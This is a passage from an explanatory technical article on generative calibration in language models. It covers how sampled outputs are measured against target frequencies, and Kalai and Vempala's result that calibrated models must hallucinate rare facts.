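# Generative calibration: whether sampled outputs match real-world frequencies

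## What it means for samples to match frequencies

A system that produces outcomes, such as a program that writes text, is generatively calibrated if each outcome occurs as often as it does in the distribution the system should match. The simplest example is a coin flip. Suppose that a researcher opens a thousand separate conversations with a language model and asks it to flip a fair coin in each one. Heads and tails are both possible results, so the researcher can only detect an error by looking at the replies together. A real coin would land heads between 469 and 531 times in about 95% of such runs, so a count of 850 would show that the model doesn't match a fair coin's frequencies. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a smaller version of this test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got heads in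 85% of 200 separate calls.

Matching frequencies matters when people use many outputs together. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives simulating survey respondents and generating synthetic data as examples. A teacher who has a model write an exam one question at a time has the same need on a smaller scale. The correct answers should fall on A, B, C and D about equally often, but they may not, even if each question is good.

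### A model as a distribution over texts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) describes a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Every possible text has some probability under the model, and these probabilities sum to one. There are too many possible texts to list, so the software generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

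Several texts can therefore express the same outcome. Suppose that after the coin request the first token is "Heads" with probability 0.5, "Tails" with probability 0.1 and "It" with probability 0.4. Suppose also that every reply beginning with "It" continues as "It landed on", followed by "heads" with probability 0.75 and "tails" otherwise. The model then produces heads with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8, so the true ratio of heads to tails is four to one. Counting only the replies that open with "Heads" or "Tails" would give five to one. For this reason Kalai and Vempala define calibration over the pieces of information that texts contain and not over tokens.

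Users can change the odds by adjusting the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before a token is drawn. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. If a model gives "heads" 85% and "tails" 15% at temperature 1, heads rises to 97% at 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At 2, heads falls to 70%. Higher temperatures bring it closer to 50%, but no finite temperature gets it there. Raising the temperature also makes tokens unrelated to coins more likely. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) found that replies above a temperature of 1.5 contained too much random text to identify a flip. Drawing every token at random therefore doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. The model has to assign the right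 probability to each outcome, and the sampling procedure has to preserve those probabilities.

A language model's probabilities come from training, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes in two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a large body of text, producing a base model, which only predicts text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant using example replies, people's preferences between replies, or rewards for good replies.

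Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in real text. It minimises the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the text's frequencies. Post-training mostly scores replies one at a time, so a model can get the highest score by giving the same well-liked reply a thousand times. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that neither stage encourages a model to match a distribution that a user asks for.

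### Stated probabilities and produced outcomes

The word "calibration" comes from the study of forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which he announces 30%, and likewise for every other probability he announces. Dawid liked this criterion partly because it doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given day, an idea he doubted had much practical meaning. The standard is modest, since a forecaster can meet it by announcing the long-run average every day, even though such forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

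The same test applies to any claim that comes with a degree of confidence. Confidence calibration means that claims held with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time.

A generator produces samples without stating their probabilities. If a machine prints either "rain" or "dry" each morning, an observer has to work out the machine's probability of printing "rain", either by running it many times under the same conditions and counting, or by reading its internal probabilities where the maker exposes them. Dawid could score a forecast of 30% against plain outcomes, wet or dry, by pooling many days, but a generator's samples have to be compared with a target distribution, meaning the frequencies they are supposed to match. A generator is calibrated if the outputs it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the target distribution. Kalai and Vempala's formal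 definition takes this average over all items to which the generator assigns the same probability, much as Dawid pools days.

A model's stated confidence can be calibrated even if its samples don't match real-world frequencies, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A model that always puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 30% has calibrated stated confidence, even if it generates a dry day every time it is prompted to invent the town's weather. Another model might generate rain on 30% of its invented days, matching the town, but always put tomorrow's chance of rain at 90%, which is far too high.

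A model can describe a distribution correctly but sample from it badly, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. They gave it a lottery with outcome A at 70% and outcome B at 30%. The model gave exactly those figures when asked to describe the distribution, but returned A in all 200 calls when asked for one draw at a time.

Generative calibration and calibrated confidence are easiest to confuse on multiple-choice exams, because the probability that a model prints "B" is also its confidence that B is correct. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show that before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training that uses rewards), the probability on each answer letter agreed well with the share of such answers that were correct, and that it agreed less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala reprint the charts but caution that they show calibration on a test, not generative calibration. Renda, Hopkins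 and Carbin (2023) had already argued in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* that the usual notion of calibration is not enough to judge the distribution of a model's samples.

### Four things "true frequency" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether a model's samples are right is about what the samples should match. At least four targets are in use.

Samples can match frequencies in **the training text**, which is the target of pretraining and of Kalai and Vempala's theory. These frequencies can differ greatly from how often events happen. For example, news archives contain many reports of plane crashes and hardly any of uneventful landings.

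**Events in the world.** A model that writes synthetic flight records for an insurer should include crashes as often as they happen on real flights. Matching their frequency in news archives would be a serious error, because news covers crashes far more than safe flights.

The frequencies to match can be those of answers or traits in a population. Jang and colleagues, for instance, compare simulated respondents' answers with those that Americans gave in Pew Research Center surveys. A faithful simulation has to reproduce people's mistakes. If 60% of a population says that crime rose last year, 60% of the simulated respondents should say so, even if crime fell.

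**A random draw described in the prompt.** A request for a fair coin flip, or for a number from 1 to 100 with equal chances, is enough to determine the target frequencies. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that models favour 42 and 7 because these numbers are common in the training data. If so, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text will produce 42 more often than the one draw in a hundred that the prompt specifies.

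Whether a model's coin flips match real-world frequencies depends on whether they are compared with sequences people make up or with flips of a real coin. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite earlier psychological research in which more than 80% of the sequences people made up began with heads. A model that began with heads 80% of the time would imitate people in such an experiment fairly well, but a fair coin lands heads first only half the time.

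A target can also change from a fact about a population to a probability set by the user. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked models for descriptions of a person wearing a coat and specified shares from the US Census, including 49.5% men and 50.5% women. Putting those figures in the prompt made them set probabilities, as in a lottery, and a user could have specified 80% women instead.

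### Counting across replies and within one reply

A researcher can collect a thousand flips by sending a thousand separate requests for one flip each, or a single request for all thousand. Renda and colleagues named these methods non-autoregressive and autoregressive sampling in 2023. The choice affects more than convenience, because in a single request each flip can depend on the ones before it.

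When each flip is a separate request, the replies are independent draws from the same distribution, so the share of heads converges on the probability the model gives to heads. Within one reply, each flip depends on the flips already written. A model can follow a run of heads with tails, so the total may come out even although no single flip was fair. The two measurements can therefore give very different results for the same model. Meta's Llama 3 gave heads in all 660 single flips at temperatures up to 1, but heads and tails were roughly even in its 20-flip sequences.

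An even total is weak evidence of randomness. A fair coin flipped 20 times gives exactly ten heads in only about 18% of attempts, so a model that produces ten heads every time is too regular. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is perfectly balanced but completely predictable. Tests of sequences therefore also measure properties such as switches between heads and tails and the lengths of runs. Eight fair flips should contain 3.5 switches on average, and long runs should occur occasionally.

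Neither procedure always matches the target distribution better. Zhao and colleagues compared 1,000 separate requests with 1,000 numbers in one reply, across 11 models and 15 distributions, and found the models bad at both but worse on separate requests. Renda and colleagues, who used the older LLaMA models and put example draws in the prompt, had found independent draws generally closer to the target. The relevant measurement depends on the use. Frequencies across replies matter for a survey simulation that makes one call per respondent, while the statistics within a reply matter for a worksheet of 20 questions written in one reply.

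### Total variation distance, entropy and log loss

Researchers in this field often measure how far samples are from a target using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a model that gives heads 85% of the time, compared with a fair coin, the distance is (0.35 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.35, so 35 of every 100 outputs would have to change for the frequencies to match. Small distances calculated from counts need some care, since even a fair coin flipped 200 times will show a distance of about 0.03 by chance.

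Entropy measures the uncertainty in a single distribution, without comparing it to a target. It is the average of the negative logarithm of each outcome's probability, weighted by that probability. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

The log loss uses the same logarithms but takes the average over real outcomes, where entropy takes it over the model's own. It shows how surprising reality is to the model. Here are three models of a coin, each scored against a coin that is in fact fair:

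| Model's probability of heads | Entropy (bits) | Log loss on a fair coin (bits) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 85% | 0.61 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.00 | infinite | 0.50 |

One entry is infinite because the last model gives tails zero probability, and tails does occur. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) treats log loss as a measure of coverage because it heavily penalizes a model that leaves out real possibilities.

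Long texts have too many possible outcomes to list and compare one by one, so Cao and colleagues compare two averages, the entropy of what the model writes and its log loss on what people wrote. If the entropy is lower, as in the 85% row, the model is overconfident and its text tends to be repetitive. If the entropy is higher, the text tends to be incoherent. The two averages must be equal if the model matches the real frequencies, but they can also be equal when it doesn't. For example, if the real coin lands heads 85% of the time and the model gives heads 50%, the model's entropy and log loss are both exactly one bit, but the total variation distance is 0.35.

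## How generative calibration is defined and measured

Generative calibration is a looser requirement than an exact match with the target. A calibrated model may give several outcomes the same probability even if the target's probabilities for them differ, as long as that probability is the average of the target's.

Kalai and Vempala express this with partitions. The target distribution p and the generator's distribution g are both defined over a finite set of items. A partition splits the items into non-overlapping groups called cells. Coarsening p means replacing each item's probability with the average in its cell, p(B)/|B|, where p(B) is the total probability of cell B and |B| is the number of items in it. The generator is calibrated to p if coarsening p by some partition gives g.

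Suppose 50% of days in a town are dry, 30% rainy, 10% foggy and 10% snowy, and a model generates these types of day with probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The model is calibrated because dry and rainy days, which it generates with probability 40% each, have an average real frequency of 40%, and foggy and snowy days each have a real frequency of 10%, the same as in the model. The model's distribution still differs from the town's by a total variation distance of 0.1.

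Equivalently, for every value z, the items that the model generates with probability z have an average probability of z under p. So we only need to check the partition whose cells are the level sets of g, meaning the sets of items to which g gives equal probability. If g is p coarsened by some other partition, each level set is a union of cells with the same average probability under p, and merging such cells doesn't change the average.

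### Miscalibration

Few models will be exactly calibrated, so Kalai and Vempala also define miscalibration as the total variation distance between g and p after averaging p within each of g's level sets. Both distributions are then constant within each level set, so the distance equals half the sum of |p(B) − g(B)| over the level sets B. In the example, dry and rainy days together make up 80% of days in both the town and the model, and the other two kinds of day make up 20% in both, so miscalibration is zero.

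Suppose the same kind of model is used for a wetter town, where 30% of days are dry, 50% rainy, 10% foggy and 10% snowy. The model generates 50% dry days, 30% rainy, 10% foggy and 10% snowy. Because it gives dry and rainy days different probabilities, they belong to separate level sets and are not averaged together. Miscalibration is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. A calibrated model can therefore give the same probability to two outcomes that differ in frequency, but if it gives them different probabilities, the difference has to be correct.

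A model that gives every item the same probability is always calibrated. If it gives each of the four kinds of weather 25%, all four fall in a single level set, and the average of p over them is 25% whatever p is. The same holds for any number of items, much as Dawid's forecaster can be well calibrated by announcing the long-run average every day. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) notes that with one cell even a constant distribution is calibrated, and that finer partitions force the model closer to p.

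Kalai and Vempala see an advantage in such a weak condition, because a learner with limited data can always reach calibration, if necessary by choosing uniformly at random, but generally can't reach the lowest possible log loss. Calibration also catches some failures that barely change log loss. Their example is a model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Its log loss per document exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is small compared with the entropy of a long document. But its miscalibration is about 0.99, because almost no real document consists of that word alone.

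### Grouping similar probabilities into bins

When level sets require exactly equal probabilities, a small change in the model's probabilities can change miscalibration sharply. If the model in the first town gave dry days 41% and rainy days 39%, instead of 40% each, the two would no longer share a level set, and miscalibration would jump from 0 to 0.09. A language model rarely gives two items exactly the same probability, so nearly every item would form its own level set, and miscalibration would be almost the same as the plain total variation distance.

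Researchers get round this by putting items with similar probabilities under g into the same bin and averaging p over each bin. Kalai and Vempala use adaptive bins. They order the items by their probability under g and place the boundaries so that each of b bins holds roughly 1/b of what the model generates. With only a few items the split is uneven, and some bins may be empty. Here are three models of the first town (50% dry, 30% rainy, 10% foggy, 10% snowy), scored by this rule:

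| Model's probabilities (dry, rain, fog, snow) | 1 bin | 3 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 22%, 24%, 26%, 28% | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With one bin, averaging p over all the items makes it uniform, so the score measures only how far the model is from uniform, regardless of the town's weather. A perfect model scores 0.30, worse than the 0.04 scored by a bad model that makes snow the most common weather. Adding bins lowers the perfect model's score and raises the bad model's, so a reported score means little without the number of bins.

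A calibrated model can get a positive adaptive score if there are too few bins, as the one-bin column shows, so Kalai and Vempala's statement that the score is zero exactly when the model is calibrated is too strong. The statement holds once 1/b is no larger than the smallest probability the model gives to anything it can generate, because the bins then coincide with the level sets. Ten bins are enough here, but a model of real text would need far more because it has an enormous number of very unlikely outputs.

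Another option is to fix bin widths on a logarithmic scale. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, set the lower edge of each bin at 90% of its upper edge, which gives about 200 bins. They also tried adaptive bins and found the results indistinguishable. Kalai and Vempala show that logarithmic bins allow a simpler score, half the sum of |p(B) − g(B)|, which compares only the total probability in each bin. At Miao and Kearns's bin width, this score is at most 0.1 below the full one. With a single bin, the simpler score is zero for every model because both totals are one.

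### Facts and tokens

The choice of item matters as much as the binning. Kalai and Vempala use an old kind of language model to show that calibrating token probabilities means little, although these probabilities are convenient to use because the software already computes them.

A trigram model predicts each token from the two before it, using counts from a corpus. Its token probabilities are calibrated almost by construction. If "her" follows "out of" half the time in the corpus, the model gives it a probability of one half. Yet trigram models mostly produce gibberish. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives both openings the same probabilities. If the openings are equally common,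 it will produce the wrong ending at least half the time, even when "her" and "his" occur as often as they should overall.

Calibration is much harder to measure when it is defined over facts. The probability a model gives a fact is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, and the number of wordings grows exponentially with length. The true distribution requires the same sum, and nobody knows that distribution for a real corpus. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure may be intractable for many models and suggest testing it in synthetic settings where each fact has one standard form.

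Miao and Kearns built such a setting from film data. Each fact was a list of six fields separated by commas, such as actor, director and year, so there was only one way to write it. They also controlled how often each fact occurred, so p was known. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reuses their set-up for this reason. When p is unknown, Miao and Kearns propose replacing it with the frequencies in the training sample and comparing the totals in each bin by their KL divergence (the extra log loss from using one distribution's probabilities in place of another's). In their film experiments, this substitute closely tracked true miscalibration, but the film data is much tidier than ordinary prose.

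*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports evidence that training on tokens can make base models remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their answers to open-ended questions. The study estimates a form of confidence calibration from repeated samples, so it doesn't establish that the models state facts as often as their training text does.

### The gap at a single threshold

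Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition that is much easier to check. Let E be the set of plausible but wrong texts, and let A be the set of texts that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|. They define δ as |g(A) − p(A)|, where g(A) is the share of the model's output that lies in A and p(A) is the share of real text that does.

When a model is asked for a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. An auditor can take a sample of real people and count how often the model gives the true date a probability above 1/364. The auditor then has the model generate birthdays for people drawn in the same way and counts how often the generated date's probability exceeded the threshold. If the shares are 60% and 70%, the estimate of δ is the difference, 0.1. With 10,000 examples of each kind, chance would move that estimate by only about 0.013 either way.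 Kalai and colleagues suggest taking the real examples from the training data, but fresh ones are safer because a model may give inflated probabilities to text it has memorised.

The auditor needs only the probabilities of particular strings, which generally take little compute to obtain for base models, and never has to add up every way of phrasing a fact. But the test is weaker than a full test of calibration. A calibrated model always has a δ of zero, because A consists of whole level sets, over which the totals of g and p agree, but a miscalibrated model can also have a δ of zero. In the wetter town, where the model swapped the frequencies of dry and rainy days, a threshold of 20% puts both kinds of day in A. They total 80% in both the model and the town, so δ is zero although miscalibration is 0.2. The uniform distribution also has a δ of zero, because no text has a probability above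 the threshold and A is therefore empty.

Training on log loss pushes δ towards zero, and a short calculation shows why. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. The sum before rescaling is s·g(A) + 1 − g(A). Using natural logarithms, the model's log loss L on real text becomes

L − p(A) ln s + ln(s·g(A) + 1 − g(A)).

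The second term comes from multiplying the probabilities of a share p(A) of real texts by s, and the third comes from the rescaling. At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is g(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s will lower the loss, so the model can't have been at a minimum.

In the birthday example, g(A) is 0.7 and p(A) is 0.6. The best choice of s is about 0.64, which brings the model's share down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Training can achieve this improvement only if the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. The argument applies to the loss on the true distribution of text, so a model that has overfitted its training sample may have a larger gap on new text. Post-training on rewards optimises a different objective, so the argument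 gives no reason to expect a small δ afterwards.

### Agreement on one chosen statistic

The same reasoning works for any numerical property of a text, such as its length or the number of questions it contains. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) call a model calibrated to a statistic f if the average of f is the same over the model's texts as over real texts. To correct a miscalibrated model, they multiply the probability of each text x by exp(α·f(x)), rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and choose the α that gives the lowest log loss. The slope of the loss with respect to α is proportional to the adjusted model's average of f minus the real average, so the two averages are equal at the minimum. If f is 1 for texts in A and 0 for all others, exp(α) corresponds to s and the gap between the averages is δ.

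Braverman and colleagues also prove that the correction lowers the loss per text by at least the square of the gap divided by twice the largest variance that f can have. A statistic that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so correcting a gap of 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.02 nats. The birthday correction lowered it by slightly more than that.

Fitting α is worthwhile because a low log loss by itself guarantees little about such averages in long texts. For a statistic between 0 and 1, Braverman and colleagues bound the gap between its averages over real and generated texts by the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two distributions. An excess loss of 0.001 nats per word adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 words, which makes the bound 1.41. That bound is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

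A generatively calibrated model can pass this test for some statistics and fail it for others. The calibrated model of the first town generates 40% dry days where the town has 50%, so it fails for the statistic "is the day dry?". Every generatively calibrated model passes for any statistic that depends only on the model's own probability for an item, because such a statistic is constant within each level set. The negative logarithm of that probability is one such statistic, so the model's entropy equals its log loss. Braverman and colleagues apply their correction to this statistic, and *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) treats the equality as an expected property of a calibrated language model. But passing the test doesn't prove generative calibration, because errors in different bins can cancel out in a single average.

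### How often a statement is made and how often it is true

When Miao and Kearns introduce generative calibration, they make the easy mistake of defining it in terms of truth. They write that a model is calibrated if, among statements it rates near q, "the proportion that are factual ...", which is the definition of confidence calibration. The formula they give shortly afterwards is the correct total variation distance, and they used it for all the miscalibration values they report, so the mistake doesn't affect their measurements.

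Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 different true statements, all equally common, and a model generates each with a probability of 0.1%. The model matches the corpus perfectly, so it is calibrated. According to the gloss, only 0.1% of its statements should be true, but all of them are. Suppose a second model chooses uniformly among those 1,000 statements and 999,000 plausible falsehoods that never appear in the corpus. It generates each statement with a probability of one in a million, which is also the statements' average probability in the corpus, so it is calibrated too. According to the gloss, one in a million of its statements should be true, but one in a thousand is.

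The two kinds of probability behave differently because a generator's probabilities must sum to one across everything it might say, whereas any number of statements can be true at once. The target p is how often the source makes a statement. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth, and defines a fact as any statement with a probability above zero in the source.

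The gloss is right for questions with exactly one correct answer, as on a multiple-choice exam. If the target always gives that answer, p is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The average of p over all the answers that a model gives with 70% probability is then the share that are correct.

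## Why a calibrated model must state falsehoods about rare facts

A model trained on a limited amount of text can't be both calibrated and always truthful. No training sample contains every fact in its source, but a calibrated model must produce statements from outside its sample at least about as often as the source does. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and most will be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on the hallucination rate, which a developer can estimate by counting facts in the training data.

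### An idealised source of text

Kalai and Vempala's main example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often type that next. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like this one will almost always describe a lunch that never happened. The theorem quantifies this conflict between prediction and truth under assumptions that make learning as easy as possible.

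The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each contains at most one statement of the relevant kind, such as what someone ate for lunch, and every such statement in the data is true. Possible false statements far outnumber true ones. If Wilkins could have eaten any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 restaurants, one statement about her Tuesday lunch is true and 999,999 are false.

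Kalai and Vempala consider their last assumption, regularity, the most important. Under this assumption, the training data give no clue about which unseen statements are true, so given the data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They must also all have the same expected frequency in the source. For example, a source meets both conditions if its true statements are chosen at random from a much larger set and their frequencies, a few high and many low, are randomly assigned among them.

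### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the share of the source's output that consists of facts absent from the training data. If it is 20%, one in five new documents from the source will state a fact that is not in the training data. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample. When the sample is the training data, this estimate is called the monofact rate.

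Suppose a sample contains ten lunch posts. Four report one lunch, three report a second, and the other three each report a lunch that appears only once. The monofact rate is 3/10, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 30% of new posts will report a lunch that isn't in the sample.

This works because a new post is in nearly the same position as a post removed at random from the sample. If one of the ten posts is removed at random, there is a three in ten chance that none of the other nine reports the same lunch. On average, the estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most one divided by the sample size.

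A single estimate can be further off. Kalai and Vempala use a known result that, with 99% probability, puts the estimate within 0.073 of the missing mass for 10,000 samples and within 0.0073 for a million. The result gives no useful bound for ten posts.

### The minimum hallucination rate

Let n be the number of training documents, R the number of facts per falsehood, and γ the probability that the guarantee fails. Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 1 is that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

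hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3R/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

The hallucination rate is the fraction of all the model's outputs that are false statements of the relevant kind. The result holds for miscalibration measured with any number of bins fixed in advance. The term 3R/γ allows for lucky guesses and a small effect of the averaging, and the last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate. The probability γ accounts for randomness both in which statements are true and in which true statements the training sample contains.

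If 2,000 of 10,000 training statements are facts that occur once, the monofact rate is 0.20. With one fact per million falsehoods and a failure probability of 0.01, the third term is 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0003, and the last is √(6 ln 600 / 10,000), or about 0.062. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about 0.138 minus miscalibration. With a million statements and the same monofact rate, the last term shrinks to 0.006, so the lower bound rises to about 0.19 minus miscalibration.

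The result holds for every learning algorithm. A larger network or a different architecture can't lower the minimum, because it comes from the information in the data. Lowering it requires changing the data or accepting some miscalibration.

### Why the bound holds

The proof relies on imagining that the model is trained first and that the facts among the unseen statements are chosen at random afterwards. The facts are actually settled before training starts, but the training procedure has no information about which unseen statements are true, so reversing the order doesn't change the probabilities.

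In the example, the source states unseen facts about 20% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model's distribution averages the source's over groups of items, so the model could produce unseen statements less often only if the averaging moved probability from unseen statements to seen ones. Suppose the model gives the same probability to 5,000 facts from the training data and 5,000 unseen statements. If there are billions of unseen statements, 5,000 chosen blindly account for almost none of that 20%, so averaging can move almost no probability from them to the seen facts. A group with many more unseen statements would include more of the 20%, but those statements would far outnumber the seen facts and keep nearly all of the group's probability.

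At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output therefore consists of unseen statements. Each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so nearly all of them are false. Miscalibration is measured as a total variation distance, so a miscalibrated model can lower the 20% by at most the amount of its miscalibration.

The shortfall from these approximations averages at most 2R, which is two in a million here. Kalai and Vempala bound the probability of a much larger shortfall using Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The shortfall therefore exceeds 0.0003, or 150 times 2R, with probability at most 0.67%. The other 0.33% of the permitted 1% allows for a bad Good–Turing estimate.

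The minimum can't be much higher than the monofact rate, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than that rate. In the example, their model picks a random fact from its training data 80% of the time and a random unseen statement the other 20%, so it hallucinates at most 20% of the time. It assigns one probability to every seen fact and another to every unseen statement, so its only miscalibration is the error in the Good–Turing estimate, which is at most 0.073 with 99% probability. It would be useless as a language model because it states common and rare facts equally often.

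### Lunches, references and arithmetic

The minimum rate at which a model states falsehoods can be high for one kind of fact and zero for another. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The theorem extends to several kinds of fact at once, with a small allowance added for each. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 100,000 lunch posts, half of which report a lunch that appears only once. The monofact rate for lunches is 5%, because those 50,000 posts are divided by all million documents. With two kinds of fact, and the same failure probability and ratio of facts to falsehoods as before, at least 4.3% of a calibrated model's documents must contain a false claim about a lunch. If a tenth of its documents are about lunch, at least 43% of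 those are false.

The theorem gives no reason for a model to invent references to published articles, because few of them should occur only once in a large corpus. Authors want readers to find their work, so even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on an institution's web pages and in several indexes. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations when Kalai and Vempala wrote, and lawyers had been fined for citing cases that didn't exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may come from limited model capacity, since a network has to store references along with everything else. If so, looking up references in a database would help, even if the database were built entirely from the training data.

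The theorem does not apply to arithmetic. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written it before. Since the rule separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, the theorem's regularity assumption fails, and there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get such statements wrong.

The benefit of more data is less clear. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many collections with a long tail of rare items, a constant fraction of the distinct items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. But the monofact rate divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of documents, and it can fall as the data grow. If the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i², a hundred times more data cuts the missing mass to about a tenth. The monofact rate will stay high if new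 documents mostly contain new facts, as new lunch posts do.

### From generating text to checking it

The 2024 theorem does not explain counting errors or invented references. Kalai and colleagues cover a wider range of errors by comparing text generation with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They argue that a calibrated model that can't tell valid texts from errors will generate errors.

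They imagine a test in which half the examples are real texts, all valid, and half are errors drawn at random from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. If V is the set of valid texts, then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the share of generated texts that are errors, and δ is the calibration gap at the single threshold 1/|E|. If errors greatly outnumber valid texts and δ is small, then for a model that misclassifies 10% of the test examples, at least about 20% of the texts it generates must be errors.

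The factor of two arises because only half of the test examples are errors, so any particular error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of being the test example. The model classifies an error as valid only if it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often as the error appears in the test.

Misclassified real texts need a separate argument, because the model's mistake is giving them too little probability. Suppose 20% of real text falls below the threshold, which adds 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate. If δ is near zero, about 20% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Little of that output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

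Birthdays show how tight the inequality can be. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A calibrated model with no information would give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the calibrated model classifies every date as an error, including the right one. It misclassifies half of the test examples, and δ is zero. The inequality therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The calibrated model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

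This reduction is useful because researchers already know many reasons why classifiers fail, and each is also a reason for calibrated models to generate errors. Besides lacking information, a model can also fail because it is too limited to represent a pattern in its data. The trigram model that confuses "her mind" with "his mind" has this limitation and misclassifies half of the test examples.

Kalai and colleagues suspect a similar limitation behind counting errors. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, the models themselves account for the difference. Decrypting a message without the key is hard for a different reason. If no practical classifier can recognise the right decryption,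 a calibrated model must usually answer wrongly, unless the text it matches often includes refusals to answer.

### Prompts and "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem covers text generated without a prompt, although most people use language models by asking questions. Kalai and Vempala noted that prompts could make falsehoods less or more likely. A prompt that already contains the relevant facts leaves the model nothing to invent, but a request to name the 15 Elves of San Salami has no true completion. The 2025 version covers prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid response.

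In its Theorem 2, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of the answers to other prompts. The training text gives this answer some of the time and otherwise abstains. A singleton is a prompt that occurs with an answer exactly once in N training examples, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. It plays the part of the monofact rate. With probability at least 99%,

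error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

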